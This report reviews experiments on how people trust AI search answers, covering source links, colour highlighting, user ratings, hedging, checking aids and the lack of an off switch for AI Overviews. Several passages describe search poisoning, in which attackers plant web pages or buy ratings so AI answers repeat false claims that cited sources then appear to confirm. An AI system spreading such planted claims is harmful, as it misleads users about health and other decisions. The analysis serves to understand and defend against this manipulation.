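For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected the AI answers that Google gave to nine searches in January 2024. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and the others included how often adults need vaccines. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then showed all nine answers to 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024.

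The wording was the same for everyone, but each person was randomly assigned one of six displays. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Display | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
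|---|---|---|---|
| Same text in an answer box, labelled as not AI | plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Source links | plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Source links, one of them wrong | all links correct | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Colour highlighting | plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlighting only | orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | plain AI answer | +0.02 | +0.02 |
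| A low share | a high share | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Paragraph on how AI answers work | plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |

People trusted the AI answer less than the same text labelled as an ordinary search result, but only by 0.04 points. The published significance test treats each person's nine ratings as if nine different people had given them, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. A check that randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times gave a p-value of 0.27, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a gap in willingness to share is stronger (p = 0.024). The "ordinary result" was also an answer box, so the experiment does not compare AI answers with a list of links.

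Source links raised trust slightly, by about 0.07 standard deviations, and wrong links raised it as much as correct ones. The researchers swapped one link in some answers, usually for a broken one and sometimes for a working link to an irrelevant page. People could notice this only by opening the link, and few seem to have done so. The group with links made 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without, or about one click for every three answers if all the extra clicks went to links. The links raised trust most among people without a college degree.

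The highlighting copied a feature of Google's chatbot. Green meant that Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers chose the highlighted sentences by hand. They describe the colours as the model's confidence, but the colours showed whether other web pages agreed.

Li and Aral's figures suggest that highlighting lowered trust only when orange appeared alone, although they write that it did so whether the confidence it showed was high or low. Nobody saw green alone. If about half the highlighted answers had only orange, the two effects in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points compared with no highlighting, while orange and green together barely changed it.

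The same arithmetic suggests that showing a high share of satisfied users raised trust by about 0.12 points and showing a low share cut it by about 0.09. The shares were random, so people were responding to ratings unrelated to the answer. An attacker who buys followers could presumably buy ratings too.

The paragraph explaining how AI answers work, which listed advantages and limitations, made no difference on average. But it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it described Google's system as reducing invented claims.

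### Less trust and better judgement

A drop in trust helps only if people lose trust mainly in the wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 people search, and the AI answer is right for 800 of them and wrong for 200. Nine in ten people follow the answer. The rest ignore it, read the links and reach the right answer 80% of the time. The search engine then adds a warning.

| | Follow a right answer | Follow a wrong answer | End up right |
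|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 90% | 800 |
| Warning that lowers both equally | 60% | 60% | 800 |
| Warning that lowers only reliance on wrong answers | 90% | 60% | 848 |

With the general warning, 48 more people escape a wrong answer, but 48 others turn away from a right answer and get it wrong. The result is a tie because the links and the AI are equally reliable in this example. More generally, an equal drop in reliance changes the share of people who end up right by

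drop × (accuracy with links − accuracy of the AI)

If the AI is right 90% of the time and people using links are right 66% of the time, as they were in the Regensburg experiment with live search results, a 30-point drop in reliance on the AI means about 7 more people in a hundred get the answer wrong. At those rates, a design would have to reduce reliance on wrong answers four to five times as much as on right ones to keep overall accuracy the same.

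When a search is poisoned and the AI answer is wrong, relying on it less helps users as long as the linked sources are accurate. But a search engine that can't identify poisoned searches has to use the same design for every search, and most of the harm from reduced reliance then falls on people whose AI answer was correct.

Li and Aral's experiment cannot show whether any display passes this test, because it measured trust and not whether people ended up believing something true. Two of the nine answers contained errors. The answer on fighting inflation recommended cutting taxes and raising government spending, which are remedies for falling prices, and the answer on vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster. Highlighting significantly lowered trust in both, but also in three of the other seven answers, on tax policy, healthcare and climate change. Source links raised trust in the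 inflation answer despite its error.

### Source links behind a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

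Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is the effect a protective design should have. In an earlier study that observed 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues similarly saw that participants were less likely to rely on an incorrect answer when its sources contained helpful information.

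This is consistent with Li and Aral's finding that wrong links raise trust as much as correct ones. People answering a factual question have a reason to open a source, while people rating an answer about gun control can judge it without opening one. In the Pew data, only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI answer led to a click on a cited source, so most people using real results pages are closer to the second situation.

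### When the cited page is the planted one

Sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study because a cited page may contradict the AI answer or fail to support it. A planted page supports the false answer because the claim came from that page.

Someone who opens a link to a manipulated source finds the same claim again, probably in more detail. In the Cornell simulation, a careful reader who opened the Reddit thread behind the invented restaurant Sol Azteca would have found that the link worked, the thread was on topic and somebody in it recommended the restaurant. Checking the source would have made the reader more confident in the false claim.

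The wrong links in Li and Aral's study were a milder case than planted pages, because a broken or irrelevant page would have given anyone who opened it a reason to doubt the answer, whereas a planted page supports it. Green highlighting can also be manipulated, because it marks agreement with other pages, which an attacker can supply.

Google advises people to check important information in more than one place, which protects them better than opening the cited source. The 49ers' list of players would have exposed Daejon Love, but there may be no such list for an invented product or a new business.

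### Colour and hedging

Colour highlighting can work when it marks the sentence that is wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of SUVs and asked them to choose the one with more cargo space for its length, for use by a delivery business. Some people used ordinary search, and others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to confuse that car's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down, and so to recommend the wrong car.

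People using the AI tool finished faster and did about as well as the others when its facts were right, but many repeated its error when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured parts of the AI's answers according to confidence. The colours reduced misplaced reliance, more than doubling accuracy on the task where the AI was wrong and leaving accuracy on the routine tasks unchanged.

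The result rests on one mistake by one old model, and in that case low confidence was a useful clue. A planted claim may not come with low confidence, because a model may assign high confidence to a sentence it copies from a page it has just fetched, particularly when several planted pages agree.

Verbal hedging has had mixed results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate. This matches the equal drop in the numerical example.

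### Tools for checking an answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They gave 162 Americans 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation by another AI model.

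The study reports how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted an answer. With 30% of the answers wrong, those two figures give the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately:

| Help provided | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33 |
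| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25 |

Compared with the full article, the paragraphs lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 7 points. They saved time but did not improve judgement. The AI explanation more than doubled acceptance of wrong answers. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, and it only sometimes pointed out errors. People were equally confident in all three groups.

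The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, the group with AI explanations would have scored best, with about 92% correct against 89% for the group with the full article. But they would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers. A company that judged designs by average accuracy could choose the one that exposes people most to a planted error.

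In this study, the articles were true and the errors were in the AI's answers. If the article itself were false, as with poisoned content, reading all of it might be no better than reading three paragraphs.

*Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), from the Regensburg group, describes a search companion that shows tips in a sidebar at set moments. For example, it suggests looking for systematic reviews after the first query, or opening a page if the person has clicked nothing for 20 seconds. It demands less effort than the group's coaching assistant because it does not hold a conversation.

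The researchers gave each of 170 people one of six medical questions and a page of ordinary links, with or without the companion. People with the companion opened about twice as many results (2.64 against 1.30) and typed more queries (1.96 against 1.12), but overall they answered correctly about as often as the others (73.0% against 73.2%).

Bink and colleagues point out that the companion helped a little on harder questions and hurt slightly on the easiest, which everyone without it got right. Each group had around 14 people per question, so one or two people could account for most of those differences. The page had no AI answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the tips would make people question one.

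### Showing disagreement or showing nothing

A search engine could tell people when its sources disagree. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. Since there were only three such texts and the contradictions were accidental, other features of the texts may have contributed. Explanations that give the case for and against a claim may also reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it, according to research cited by Irons and colleagues.

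Showing disagreement would help mainly on well-covered subjects, since in a data void the sources may all agree with the attacker.

Search engines could also withhold the AI answer when the risk of error is high. This may help because someone who remains unsure about a treatment is safer than someone who believes a false answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that simply making AI advice available made people much less likely to decline to answer a question when they were unsure. One version of the experiment, with 310 people, used prewritten AI responses that were all wrong. In a related experiment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and AI advice nearly doubled their confidence.

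However, withholding answers removes right and wrong ones alike, so the formula for an equal drop applies. Withholding helps only on searches where people using links do better than the AI.

Google seems to have withheld AI answers to health questions more often in the past. In late 2024, Li and Aral found them on only 51% of health queries, while Agnoli and colleagues got them for nearly all the health questions they sent in September 2026.

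### Four lines and a button

A collapsed answer shows its opening lines and a button for the rest. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a collapsed AI summary of the top five results to a search engine for social science publications and data. The summary showed four lines, or about half its text, until the user expanded it. Thirty social scientists and students searched for up to ten minutes with the summaries and up to ten without.

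People expanded a summary 0.97 times per task on average. They changed their query about four times per task, so if every query brought up a new summary, they expanded roughly one in five. They opened slightly fewer results when summaries were present (3.83 against 4.67), but the difference could be due to chance. Half preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and at least one person had not noticed the summaries.

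Collapsing therefore reduces how much of an AI answer people read. But the researchers planted no errors, and their users were looking for documents to read, not trying to find out whether a treatment works. An AI answer to a yes-or-no question usually gives its verdict in the first lines, which stay visible when the answer is collapsed. Collapsing hides the supporting detail and, on some phones, the source links.

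Hiding the whole answer behind a button would be a stronger intervention, closer to withholding it. This would probably reduce reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, and the people who pressed the button might be those who trusted AI most.

### What people can turn off

Google treats AI Overviews as a core feature that users can't turn off, and people have to choose the "Web" filter after each search to avoid them. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) confirmed in October that only workarounds were available. CivAI's *How to* guide recommends browser extensions that hide AI Overviews, or search engines such as DuckDuckGo that let users turn off AI summaries.

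A setting that Google announced on 30 November in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) lets people keep their search history while opting out of its use to train AI. It does not affect whether AI answers appear.

Schools have asked for search without AI. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that schools that ban AI will lose Google Search on student accounts from early 2027, because nobody can disable AI Overviews and AI Mode within it. New York City has a one-year moratorium on generative AI in its public schools up to eighth grade, and its mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its monopoly to force AI into schools. The moratorium restricts what schools may use but does not require Google to offer Search without AI.

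Tangermann (2026) reports in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that Google said the change gave schools "more choice, not less". Google also plans to have AI Overviews guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. It can therefore vary the display for an entire group of users, and could presumably offer them a collapsed or link-only version.

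An option to turn off AI answers would help the people who used it, but they would probably be those who already distrust the answers. In the raw-milk experiment, answers about the benefits of raw milk had more influence on people who trusted AI, who have little reason to look for such an option.

Website owners have gained more control than readers. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) describes a new setting that lets a site opt out of Google's AI search features. This could make poisoning easier, because a health charity that opts out may remove a page that would have contradicted a planted claim, while the attacker has an incentive to stay in.
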